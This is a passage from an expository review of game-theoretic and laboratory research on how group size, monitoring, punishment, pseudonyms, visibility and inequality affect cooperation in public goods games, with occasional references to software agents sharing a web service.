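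Sugaya and Wolitzky measure a monitoring system by its channel capacity, the most information its signals can carry about what the players did. They showed that when players make independent mistakes, the capacity needed to sustain cooperation under any monitoring system rises in proportion to the number of players, for a given level of patience. If capacity per player is far too low, the players do little better than in a single round. Random audits come close to the theoretical best, falling short by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the group size.

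This result suggests that records of individual conduct support cooperation in large groups better than measures of the total do. A market price or the size of a fish stock gives about the same amount of information however many people affect it, so members of larger groups that rely on it must be more patient to sustain cooperation. Ratings of each seller on a platform such as eBay give more information as sellers join. In the shared web service, the delay that all users experience is like the price, and a log of each client's requests is like the ratings.

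Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-permitted cartel of more than 7,000 producers. The federation monitors each producer's sales. It can search the premises of those who break its rules, impound their syrup, fine them and eventually seize their farms. Fear that cheating would start a price war does not appear to be the reason members obey.

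In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) use differential privacy to study the same limit. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data barely affects what others can observe. They argue that many ordinary signals in large games come close to providing this guarantee. When a signal reveals almost nothing about any one player, players have little reason to fear retaliation, so they play nearly as they would if the game were not repeated.

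### Who pays for punishment

Someone must still bear the cost of monitoring and punishing. Suppose that in the public goods game with *k* = 2, a member can spend one unit to turn a defector into a permanent contributor. The punisher receives 2/*n* from each contribution the former defector makes, so it recovers the cost in two rounds in a group of four but needs 32 rounds in a group of 64. Everyone else gets the same benefit without spending anything. The incentive to leave punishment to others, known as second-order free-riding, therefore grows with the group for the same reason as the incentive to withhold contributions.

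Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) replied in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. In earlier models, punishers acted alone and automatically, and in experiments where people punish without coordinating, the costs often exceed the gains from extra cooperation. In the new model, members of a group of 18 who are willing to punish first give up some of their payoff to signal it. They punish only if enough others have also signalled, and otherwise lose only what they gave up to signal.

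The model also assumes that each punisher loses less when more of them punish together, on the grounds that a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone. In the main calculations, each punisher's loss falls with the square of the number of punishers. Four punishers each lose one sixteenth as much as a lone punisher would, and together they lose a quarter as much.

In this model, members who cooperate under threat but never punish can spread, but they replace the members who defect until punished, and the punishers survive. When a group has exactly the minimum number of punishers, punishment and cooperation would both end if any one of them stopped, and that member would lose more than it gained by not punishing. These groups keep punishment worthwhile on average, and the population settles into a mixture of punishers and others. When the minimum is four punishers out of 18, groups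 obtain about two thirds of the gains possible with higher minimums.

Punishers can also spread from small numbers, but only under some conditions. When a contribution creates benefits worth four times its cost and relatedness is 0.07, roughly the level in human foraging groups, punishers who require a team of two, three or four can invade a population that has none. They cannot invade when the benefits are only twice the cost. Boyd and colleagues report that the result extends to groups of 72 if the benefit-to-cost ratio is somewhat higher.

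The reply depends heavily on the assumption that the total burden of punishing falls as more members take part. If the total stays the same however many share it, punishers must be much more common before they can compete with members who don't punish. The assumption fits a confrontation between people better than it fits reading request logs, which takes the same work however many members later act on the findings. The model also assumes that members already know who defected, so it solves the problem of who bears the burden of punishment but leaves open who does the work of monitoring.

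### Cooperation among strangers

Players cannot punish a defector individually if they cannot recognise it later. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed that a community can sometimes cooperate even then, with each member knowing only its own experience. Pei (2023) describes the model in *Lecture 16*, from a course on repeated games. In every round, all players are paired at random, and they never learn whom they have met. Two cooperators receive 1 each and two defectors receive 0. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 + *g* and its partner loses *l*.

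Everyone begins by cooperating, but a player who encounters a defection defects against all later partners. Defection then spreads and eventually reaches the player who started it. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so defection reaches most of a population of 1,000 in about ten rounds and most of a million in about twenty. A patient player therefore has a reason not to defect first, even in a large population.

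It is harder to give victims a reason to spread the defection. A player who has just met the first defector knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating. Continuing to cooperate slows the collapse, and in a large population it carries little risk of meeting another defector in the next round. Kandori's solution works only if the loss *l* is large enough that even this small risk is not worth taking. Pei points out that the necessary loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. The arrangement is also fragile, because a single mistake ends cooperation for everyone. If 1,000 players each defect by mistake 1% of the time, about ten do so in every round.

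In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison improved the scheme by adding an amnesty. After each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, everyone cooperates again. Because the punishment may end soon, victims have less to gain from slowing its spread and are more willing to defect when the rule requires it. Cooperation is then possible for any values of *g* and *l* if the players are patient enough, and it survives rare, independent mistakes.

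An amnesty does not help much against players who always defect, because they defect again after each fresh start. A player who suspects there are many of them may see no point in cooperating. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) proved that, under fairly general conditions, cooperation in this game breaks down almost completely when players are anonymous and uncertain how many such defectors there are.

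Contagion also depends on victims being able to gain by defecting. If sellers can cheat buyers, however, a cheated buyer still expects the next seller to be honest, so refusing to buy would only hurt the buyer. In *Enforcing social norms*, Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solve this problem by having buyers delay their response. By the time a cheated buyer stops trusting sellers, the buyer expects cheating to have spread widely enough to make distrust the better choice. In Pei's account, this result requires patient members and a community above a certain size.

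Duffy and Xie (2016) extended Kandori's model to groups of more than two, which separates the effect of group size from that of population size. When the groups are pairs, contagion supports cooperation more easily in a smaller population. When the population is fixed and its members are patient, larger groups make cooperation easier, because a defection reaches more people at once and a victim can do less to slow its spread. Adding agents can therefore help this form of cooperation if it makes the groups larger, or hurt it if it makes only the population larger.

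### Reputation and replaceable names

Kandori's article also shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates these labels by a fixed rule. For example, a member might lose its good standing by defecting against someone in good standing. Strangers then need to see only each other's current label, so although a larger population needs more labels, no member has to remember all its partners.

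Labels stop working if a member can discard a bad one and return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established members until they have built up a reputation. If a member can gain 10 by cheating and then change its name without penalty, it must lose at least 10 from this treatment to be deterred. Honest newcomers must accept the same treatment, since nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

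Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population whose members come and go, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they earn a reputation. The overall burden of this treatment depends on how many members are new. If a population doubles within the time it takes to earn a reputation, about half its members are being treated this way.

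An entry fee would let established members trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out honest people who expect to gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick also describe a way to use encryption to give each person one free pseudonym that they cannot replace. This links each person's actions to one another but not to a legal name. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) considers verified pseudonyms for online communities, where users can now escape the consequences of abuse by abandoning a damaged reputation.

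A party can also use many names at once. The computer scientist John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002. He argued that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can rule out the attack only under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have nearly equal computing resources. The problem is especially relevant to software agents because they are easy to copy.

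False names can defeat several of the mechanisms above. Suppose four members of a public goods game with *k* = 2 contribute one unit each and receive 2 each. If one of them adds four names that contribute nothing, the game divides the same 8 units into eight shares. The three honest members receive 1 each, no more than if they had kept their units, and the owner of the false names collects 5. An agent can also use false names to vouch for one another's reputations, or to make it look as though enough punishers are ready to act. In the model of Boyd and colleagues, signalling lowers an agent's payoff, which would limit the last of these tricks if the loss applied separately to each name.

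### Many agents, few neighbours

If each agent always plays with the same three others, the retaliation threshold stays at 0.33 and 96% of rounds pass without a slip, whether the population has a hundred agents or a million.

Personal retaliation can sustain cooperation only if partnerships last and groups are small. If a service reshuffles 1,000 agents into groups of four every round, an agent meets any given other agent about once every 333 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a payoff 333 rounds away is worth less than 4% of its full value. The threat of personal retaliation then has almost no effect, and the agents must rely on contagion or reputation.

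In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) simulated as many as 2.56 million players with fixed neighbours on a grid. Each player belonged to several overlapping groups of nearby players and tended to copy others who earned more. In a population that mixes freely, cooperators die out under this kind of imitation unless each unit they contribute returns at least one unit to them. On the grid they could survive with a lower return, because they formed clusters and benefited from one another's contributions.

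Szolnoki and Perc varied group size from 5 to 445 and found that cooperators in larger groups could survive on a much lower own return (the multiplier divided by group size). The effect was strongest when players could copy only their nearest neighbours. However, this comparison lets the multiplier rise with group size. In one simulation with groups of 301, defectors took over at an own return of 0.24, which means a multiplier of about 72. With a multiplier of 2, the own return in such a group would be less than 0.01. The advantage of large groups on the grid therefore applies to goods that many can share without using them up, and is no reason to expect users to hold back when they must divide a fixed capacity.

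Even when clusters of cooperators did well at first, they could collapse. As defectors became rare in the large groups, each remaining defector had more cooperators to exploit, including distant ones. In some simulations, defectors almost disappeared, then earned so much that their strategy spread through the whole population.

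## Laboratory experiments with people: the effect of numbers

Selfish players in a public goods game contribute nothing at any group size, so any effect of numbers on people must come from other motives, such as concern for others or conditional cooperation. Economists have looked for such effects since the 1970s, mostly with a version of the game in which each participant decides in every round how many tokens to contribute and keeps the rest. Participants usually play ten rounds with the same anonymous group and see the total contributed after each round. In small groups they typically start by contributing 30% to 50% of their tokens, then gradually give less. The share contributed is also the group's welfare efficiency.

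### Separating numbers from the own return

In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) tested groups of 4 and 10 people, with returns of 0.3 and 0.75 to each person from their own contribution, to separate the effect of group size from the effect of that return. They concluded that larger groups do worse if growth lowers the return, but they found no effect of group size when the return stayed the same.

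A group of ten may be too small to show how a crowd behaves, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested groups of up to 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students. No laboratory had enough seats, so in most of the experiments the students logged in from campus computers over several weeks and earned up to three points towards their course grade instead of cash. The table shows the average share of tokens that groups contributed in the two studies.

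| Study | Own return | 4 members | 10 members | 40 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.3 | 13% | 29% | – | – |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | 50% | 46% | – | – |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.3 | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

These averages come from *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2015), which re-analysed both studies with each group as a single observation. At an own return of 0.75, group size made no significant difference in either study. At 0.3, groups of 40 contributed significantly more than groups of 4 or 10. The difference between 13% and 29% in the 1988 data was also significant, so larger numbers alone seem to have raised contributions in that study after all.

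The likely reason is that a group of four has little to gain when the own return is 0.3. Each contributed token is worth 1.2 tokens to the whole group. If everyone contributes all 50 of their one-cent tokens, each member earns 10 cents more per round than if nobody contributes. In a group of 100, each member gains $14.50 at the same return. At a return of 0.75, each member gains $1.00 even in a group of four.

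Two features of the experiments for course credit may have exaggerated the effect. First, the software recorded a contribution of zero for anyone who missed a round, and in the later rounds absences reached 60% in groups of four with the low own return, compared with 35% to 45% in groups of 100. Second, contributing lowered a student's credit less in large groups. Points depended on where a student's earnings fell between the lowest and highest amounts possible in their group, and this range widens as the group grows. With an own return of 0.3, contributing everything in every round lowered a student's credit by about 1.3 points in a group of four but only 0.07 points in a group of 100. However, three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single sitting contributed even more than those playing for credit.

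Later work supports a modest positive effect of group size. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) recruited 1,110 people from the general population for groups of 10, 40 and 100. Their data record, *Group Size and the (In)Efficiency of Pure Public Good Provision [Dataset]*, reports that a tenfold increase in size raised efficiency by 10 percent. Large groups had about as many free-riders as small ones, but those who contributed gave more. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments, Jennifer Zelmer also found a positive effect of size, though it was significant only at the 10% level.

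### Crowds with almost no own return

An own return of 0.3 is high for a large group, because each token contributed is then worth 30 tokens to a group of 100. Olson was pessimistic about large groups in which no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone. Isaac and colleagues came closer to this case by testing groups of 40 with an own return of 0.03. Contributions in these groups fell much faster than in the other groups of 40, and they reached zero by the last round in the one group that played for cash.

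Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, linked laboratories at four German universities over the internet, with a silent video connection so that participants could see that the others were real. The experiments involved 5,160 people, all playing for cash. The first series compared groups of 8, in which a participant got back 25 cents for each euro contributed, with groups of 60 and 100, in which a participant got back only two or four cents.

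In the first round, members of the large groups contributed 26% to 39% of their money, compared with 42% in the groups of eight. Over all ten rounds, groups of 100 with an own return of 0.04 averaged 23%, and the groups of eight averaged 27%, which was not significantly more. Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong to expect large groups with a tiny own return to provide almost nothing.

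That conclusion holds better for the early rounds than for the late ones. By round ten, the large groups contributed 3% to 8%, while the groups of eight contributed 13%. The comparison also favoured the groups of 100, because a contributed euro was worth about four euros to them and only two to a group of eight.

In the large groups, a small change in a contributor's own return affected contributions more than a large change in group size. Doubling the return from 0.02 to 0.04 raised average contributions from 11% to 20% in groups of 60 and from 13% to 23% in groups of 100. Increasing the group from 60 to 100 members at the same return raised them by only two or three percentage points.

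Weimann and colleagues explain both effects by salience, meaning how obvious it is that everyone gains if everyone contributes. They measure salience as the own return minus 1/*n*. If the return were 1/*n*, contributing would be pointless because the group would get back only what its members put in. In a group of 60 with an own return of 0.02, the difference is 0.003, so a participant could easily overlook the mutual gain. In a group of eight with a return of 0.25, it is 0.125. They predicted that contributions would rise with this difference, steeply at first and then more slowly.

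They tested the prediction with eight new combinations of group size and own return. Groups of 20 people with a return of 0.06 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 both have a difference of 0.01, and they contributed similar amounts, 12% and 13%. In statistical comparisons covering 104 groups, a curve based on this difference fitted the data best in eight of twelve cases. The other measures tested included the share of members who must contribute before contributors break even.

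The test is not fully independent because 40 of the 104 groups came from the first series, which had suggested the idea. No one measured what participants noticed. The difference also reflects the size of the gain from cooperation, so people may have responded to that rather than to how obvious the gain was.

The largest experiment, reported by Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, compared a group of 1,000 with a group of 100 over 14 daily rounds. Each contributed point returned 0.01 points to every member of the larger group and 0.1 to every member of the smaller one, so it was worth ten points in total to either group. The two groups' average contributions were indistinguishable throughout. There was only one group of 1,000, but the result suggests that a group of 100 already behaves much like a group of 1,000.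 The way the experimenters displayed other people's contributions made more difference than group size.

### Where larger groups cooperate less

Most of these experiments began with groups of four, which may already be large enough to make cooperation difficult. Nosenzo and colleagues therefore added groups of two and three to a study of 364 students at the University of Nottingham. With an own return of 0.3, they again found that larger groups contributed more (23% in groups of eight and 11% in groups of four). Smaller groups would have had no reason to cooperate at this return, because a contributed token would have been worth less to all the members together than a kept one was to its owner. With an own return of 0.75, pairs contributed 72%, groups of three 55%, groups of four 65% and groups of eight 49%.

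At the high own return, groups of every size started with contributions of 71% to 77%. Contributions stayed fairly steady in pairs until the last round but declined in larger groups, fastest in groups of eight. One explanation is that conditional cooperators stop contributing when they find a free-rider among them, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. If one person in ten never contributes, 19% of pairs and 57% of groups of eight would include such a person. At the low own return, contributions collapsed at both group sizes, so there was little room for larger groups to contribute even less.

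Group size seems to affect what people expect of others more than how they respond to them. Gächter and Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, asked participants how much they would contribute if the rest of the group contributed various amounts. The answers were similar in groups of 3 and 9, and again in groups of 3 and 30. Differences in actual cooperation came mostly from what participants believed others would do.

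Larger groups also cooperate less in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015) compared this game with a public goods game, using participants from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant made one decision about what to do with 10 cents.

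In the public goods game, each player's own return on a contribution was 0.5. Average contributions rose from 3.9 cents in groups of 4 to 6.9 cents in groups of 40, and the proportion of players who gave everything rose from about 30% to 61%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who gave up 10 cents created 30 cents for the other players to divide. Cooperation fell from 41% of players in pairs to 26% in groups of 11. The evidence for the prisoner's dilemma result is weaker (*p* = 0.04, compared with 0.0002 for the public goods result).

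Two common accounts of unselfish behaviour each fit one of these results. People who care about the group's total should contribute more in the larger public goods game, where their 10 cents produce $2.00 instead of 20 cents. They should cooperate equally at both sizes of the prisoner's dilemma, because one player's cooperation always produces 30 cents in total. People who dislike being better off than others should cooperate less in the larger prisoner's dilemma, because defecting puts them only 13 cents ahead of each of ten cooperators, compared with 40 cents ahead of a single cooperating partner. In the public goods game, defecting puts a player 10 cents ahead of every contributor at either size.

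The participants never interacted as a group. Barcelo and Capraro had 66 people in the 40-player condition and afterwards drew two overlapping groups of 40 from them to calculate payments. The experiment therefore measures how people respond when they read that a group is large, but not how a large group develops as its members react to one another.

### How the shape of the benefit reconciles the results

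Barcelo and Capraro suggest that the effect of group size depends on how each member's gain from full cooperation changes as the group grows. In one game, each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every member, so full cooperation doubles everyone's money in a group of 4 and multiplies it by 20 in a group of 40. In their prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation triples everyone's money whatever the group's size. Larger groups cooperated more in the first game and less in the prisoner's dilemma.

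Many real benefits grow at first and then level off. A hospital that needs 50 litres of blood gains nothing from the fifty-first. In such cases the two effects together should make cooperation highest at an intermediate group size, a pattern several field studies report. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) tested this with 1,195 people, using twelve group sizes from 3 to 100. Each player could pay 10 cents to give every member 5 cents, but contributions after the tenth added nothing.

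Cooperation rose with group size up to 15 members and then slowly declined. Capraro and Barcelo had expected the turning point at 10. They chose 15 after seeing the results and fitted a separate line on either side of it. Both slopes were significant, but a standard test for a single curve was not. The decline in the cooperation rate may not have been harmful, since ten contributors were enough at any size. A group of 100 would have earned the most in total with just 10% of its members cooperating.

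A follow-up, *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019), did not find the peak. The same people played in groups of different sizes, with benefits that levelled off after either 10 or 20 contributors. Cooperation increased with group size, and the odds of cooperating were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of 5. Whether benefits levelled off at 10 or 20 contributors made no difference. However, everyone played in the largest groups first and the smallest last, over several months, so the difference may reflect people becoming less cooperative with time. Also, only 107 of 200 recruits made every decision. Laboratory support for a peak at an intermediate group size is therefore mixed.

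The experiments provide more evidence about benefits that members must divide, as on a busy web service. As the group grows, each member's return from their own contribution falls, while the contribution's total value stays the same. Several studies happen to include pairs of conditions that fit this case.

| Total value to the group of one unit contributed | Smaller group | Larger group | Study |
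|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 members: 12% | 60 members: 11% | Weimann and colleagues |
| 2 | 8 members: 27% | 100 members: 13% | Weimann and colleagues |
| 2.4 | 40 members: 19% | 60 members: 20% | Weimann and colleagues |
| 3 | 4 members: 50% | 10 members: 29% | Isaac and Walker |
| 3 | 4 members: 43% | 10 members: 26% | Isaac and colleagues |
| 3.6 | 30 members: 26% | 60 members: 26% | Weimann and colleagues |
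| 30 | 40 members: 39% | 100 members: 40% | Isaac and colleagues |

When experiments compare two group sizes, contributions are considerably lower in the larger group if the smaller one has four or eight members, but hardly differ if the smaller one has 20 or more. The comparison between 100 and 1,000 people fits this pattern. So does a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Barcelo and Capraro cite, in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five cooperated about equally.

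The cost of contributing may explain much of this. When a contributed token is worth three tokens to the group, a contributor's net loss rises from 0.25 to 0.7 tokens as the group grows from 4 to 10 members. When it is worth 3.6, the loss rises only from 0.88 to 0.94 as the group grows from 30 to 60. This does not explain the last row of the table, where the loss also rose from 0.25 to 0.7 but contributions held steady. The gain from cooperation was so large in that case that people may have given less attention to the cost.

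### Small stakes, short games and ready-made groups

Participants in these experiments had little money at stake. The online players each had about 10 cents to decide over, and the German participants earned an average of about €15 for a 90-minute session. An agent's principal may have much more at stake in a shared budget or service.

The games were also short, and participants knew when they would end. Isaac and colleagues ran a few longer games with experienced players in groups of ten. Contributions fell from 58% to 7% over 40 rounds, and from 51% to 19% over 60. The decline was slower in longer games, which suggests that people considered how many rounds remained as well as what had happened so far. A ten-round experiment may therefore exaggerate how quickly cooperation decays in a lasting group. These sessions did not test whether a longer game helps a group of 100 as much as a group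 of ten.

Finally, the experimenters assembled the group, explained what counted as a contribution, collected the tokens and paid out the proceeds. Participants were therefore spared the work of organising, which Olson thought was a heavier burden in large groups. The experiments also removed some advantages of small groups, because participants in groups of four, like those in groups of a hundred, were strangers at separate computers. Weimann and colleagues point out that members of a small group outside the laboratory usually know one another, talk face to face and can apply social pressure.

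## Laboratory experiments with people: punishment, visibility and inequality

In most of the experiments so far, participants could respond to a free-rider only by contributing less, which also hurt everyone who had contributed. Many real groups can single out a free-rider, and their members usually know something about one another. Economists have added these features to the public goods game one at a time.

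### Paying to fine free-riders

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; final version 2000) set the standard design. In each round, four people received 20 tokens each, and contributors got back 0.4 tokens for every token they contributed. They then saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign each one up to ten penalty points. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and all ten cost 30. The screen listed the others in a new order every round so that nobody could track a particular member. The 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

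A selfish player would never buy a punishment point and would leave the fining to others, which is called second-order free-riding. The students punished anyway, and contributions rose sharply.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | No fines, all rounds | No fines, last round | Fines, all rounds | Fines, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

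When participants gained the option to punish halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had been fined. The threat was credible, because participants did punish heavily. In groups that stayed together, members who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received almost seven punishment points, which took away about two thirds of their earnings from that round. Participants also punished people they would never meet again. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, which other students reported feeling toward imagined free-riders in a questionnaire.

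The punisher and the punished both lose money when a fine is imposed, so higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings. In the first round, groups earned roughly 40% less with punishment than without. Groups that kept the same members were earning more with punishment by the fourth round, and reshuffled groups by the ninth. In the last round, punishment raised earnings by about 20% in the fixed groups and about 10% in the reshuffled ones.

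A much larger experiment found that punishment usually fails to raise overall welfare. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (from 2 to 20) and length (from 1 to 30 rounds). Each version ran with and without punishment. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80%, but welfare efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63. (In their version of the measure, 0 means that nobody contributes, so heavy fines can push it below 0.) In a second wave, which repeated 20 new versions several times each, efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect varied widely among these 20 versions, with punishment cutting efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in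 one and raising it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

One likely reason these results differ from Fehr and Gächter's is that the online groups already contributed most of their money without punishment, so fines had less room to raise contributions. The ability to chat was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Punishment was more beneficial in longer games only when members could chat, which suggests that the late gains in Fehr and Gächter's silent groups may not be typical.

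Alsobay and colleagues do not single out group size as an important predictor. But their statistical model already took into account how well each version had gone without punishment, so this result concerns only whether size changes the effect of punishment, and only in groups of up to 20 members.

### How many members, and how many each can watch

A larger group contains more potential punishers, but each has more people to monitor. In *Punishing free-riders*, Carpenter (2006) tried to separate these two effects with 735 students in groups of five or ten that were reshuffled every round. Depending on the condition, each participant could monitor and fine all the other members, half of them, one, or none.

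Groups of ten contributed at least as much as groups of five. When participants could fine all or half of the others, contributions did not decline in groups of five and rose to nearly 100% in groups of ten. When each could fine only one other member, contributions were no higher than without punishment. The number of people each member could monitor and fine therefore mattered much more than the size of the group. Because the same limit applied to monitoring and fining, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

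People left some of the punishing to others. Carpenter estimates that, for similar amounts of free-riding, participants in groups of ten spent about 2.5 experimental francs less on fines per round than those in groups of five. Average spending was 2.8 francs. Even so, contributions were no lower in the larger groups. Free-riders responded nearly twice as strongly to each penalty point when half the group could fine them as when everyone could, and hardly at all when only one person could.

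Whether each member must watch a fixed number of the others or a fixed share of them matters a great deal in larger groups. In a group of five, half the others is two people. A group of 256 needs 512 acts of watching per round if watching two people is still enough, but about 32,600 if each member must watch half the others. Carpenter's conditions go from watching one person straight to watching half the group, so the results are consistent with either possibility.

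The economist Marco Casari pointed out another problem in 2005. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings, and people in larger groups earn more at the same own return. If everyone contributes 20 francs and the own return is 0.75, members earn 75 francs in a group of five and 150 in a group of ten, so a one-franc point removes twice as much in the larger group. One comparison avoids this problem, because groups of five with an own return of 0.75 and groups of ten with 0.375 earn the same per person if they contribute the same amounts. Carpenter estimated that unrestricted punishment raised contributions more in these groups of ten than in the groups of five.

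Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2011), in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, removed the problem by making every token spent on a fine take exactly three from the target. They compared groups of 4 with groups of 40, using 560 students in Hangzhou. The groups stayed together for ten rounds with fines and ten without. The own return was 0.4 in the small groups and in half of the large ones. In the other large groups it was 0.04, as when members must divide a good of fixed total value. The figures below average over the two orders of play, and "low contributors" are those in roughly the bottom quarter of their group in a given round.

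| Group size | Own return | Contributed without fines | Contributed with fines | Tokens each member spent on fines in ten rounds | Low contributors fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 35% | 62% | 8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 48% | 76% | 30 | 73% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 12% | 29% | 9 | 41% |

With the own return held at 0.4, punishment worked about as well in groups of 40 as in groups of 4, but members of the large groups spent more than three times as much on it. With the lower return, they spent about the same as members of the small groups, but by the last round fines raised contributions by only about 3 tokens out of 20, compared with nearly 11 in the small groups.

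Xu and colleagues blame a lack of coordination. If one member of a group of four free-rides and the other three each buy one punishment point, the free-rider receives all three. In a group of 40 with ten free-riders, if the other thirty each buy one point and pick a target at random, free-riders still receive three points on average. But nearly one free-rider in five receives one point or none, while others receive more than enough to change their behaviour. Punishers cannot see whom the others are fining, so they cannot spread the points evenly.

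By these figures, punishment appears to have gained members far more than it cost them only in the large groups with the high return, where each contributed token was worth 16 to the group. In the groups of four, the extra contributions were worth about 32 tokens to each member over ten rounds, while fines cost each member up to 33, counting those imposed and received. In the groups of 40 with the low return, members gained about 21 tokens and lost up to 36. The exact amounts are uncertain because there were only six large groups at each return. But for a good that members must divide, going from 4 to 40 members seems to have turned punishment from roughly break-even into a loss, even though everyone could still fine anyone.

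One remedy is to put a single person in charge of punishment. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* compared groups in which everyone could punish with groups in which only one member could, and concluded that a single punisher can restrain free-riding. In Carpenter's weakest condition, by contrast, everybody watched one person and nobody saw the whole group. A single punisher doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, but somebody must be willing to do the job or be paid for it, as forest guards are in some villages.

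### Attaching contributions to a face

Fehr and Gächter's participants were anonymous, but fines still increased cooperation because they took effect immediately. Even without fines, visibility can influence people who care what others think of them.

Andreoni and Petrie (2004), in *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, tested separately the effects of seeing what people gave and seeing who they were. Students played in groups of five, and each got back 0.5 of every unit they contributed. All of them learned the group's total contribution. Some also saw each member's contribution, some saw photographs of the members, and some saw both, with each amount under the contributor's photograph. They played eight rounds with one group before moving to the next.

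| What members saw besides the total | Average contribution | Share of decisions to give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 30% | 40% |
| Individual amounts | 27% | 46% |
| Photographs | 40% | 22% |
| Amounts under photographs | 48% | 22% |

Contributions rose significantly above the first condition only when people saw both faces and individual amounts. Individual amounts alone had no such effect, although Fehr and Gächter's groups used the same information well once members could fine one another. Knowing what each person contributed seems to help only when it leads to consequences.

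Showing amounts with photographs mainly reduced the share of people who began by giving little. Andreoni and Petrie counted as "laggards" those who gave five tokens or fewer out of 20 at the start of at least four of their five groups. Laggards made up 5% of participants when amounts appeared under photographs and 25% to 38% otherwise. Generous starters also influenced others, who gave more in groups where generous starters outnumbered laggards, but only when individual amounts were visible.

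In another condition, members could choose between a public pot that displayed their contribution under their photograph and an otherwise identical pot that kept it secret. They put 53% of their tokens into the public pot and 3% into the secret one. When the screen showed only whether someone had given 0–14 or 15–20 tokens, the share of contributions at exactly 15 rose from 12% to 32%, while the average contribution hardly changed. This suggests that many participants gave just enough to look generous.

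The evidence has limits. Contributions fell towards the end of each eight-round game even with photographs, and in the last round, showing amounts beneath the photographs made no difference. The statistical tests also treated participants who had influenced one another as independent, which overstates the precision of the results. All the participants came from one university, so they may have expected to run into one another afterwards, whereas people who see only a username on a website have no reason to expect that.

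Alsobay and colleagues varied whether members could see what others had earned and been fined. Punishment had better results in longer games with chat, but the improvement was smaller when members could see this information. Perhaps seeing free-riders earn more discouraged contributors, or punishers feared revenge, but the experiment could not show which.

Very few of these experiments vary both visibility and group size. Andreoni and Petrie used only groups of five, in which four photographs are easy to take in. In a group of a hundred, people might not notice any one face, or the larger audience might make free-riding more embarrassing. Carpenter varied both size and monitoring but stopped at ten members. Alsobay and colleagues went up to 20, but everyone in their games saw what every member had contributed, and that information becomes harder to collect and read as a group grows.

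### Unequal stakes

Inequality can make it harder for a group to agree on who should pay. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied a collective-risk dilemma. Group members contributed in several steps towards a fixed target, and if they fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing all their remaining money. Groups with unequal endowments were less likely to reach the target. Groups succeeded far more often when their members could communicate. Successful groups tended to even out their members' wealth as the game went on, with the rich signalling early that they were willing to give more.

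A small example suggests why those early signals help. Suppose four people with 30 units each must collect 48. If each gives 12, they keep 18, which is more than the 15 they could expect on average if they gave nothing and the group failed. Now suppose two of them have 45 and two have 15. Giving 12 each would leave the poorer members with 3, less than the 7.5 they could expect if the group failed, so they should refuse. The richer two must give more, but they cannot profitably cover the whole sum. If each rich member pays between 16.5 and 22.5 and the poor make up the rest, everyone can expect to do at least as well as if the group failed. The group can still fail if its members do not settle on the same division in time.

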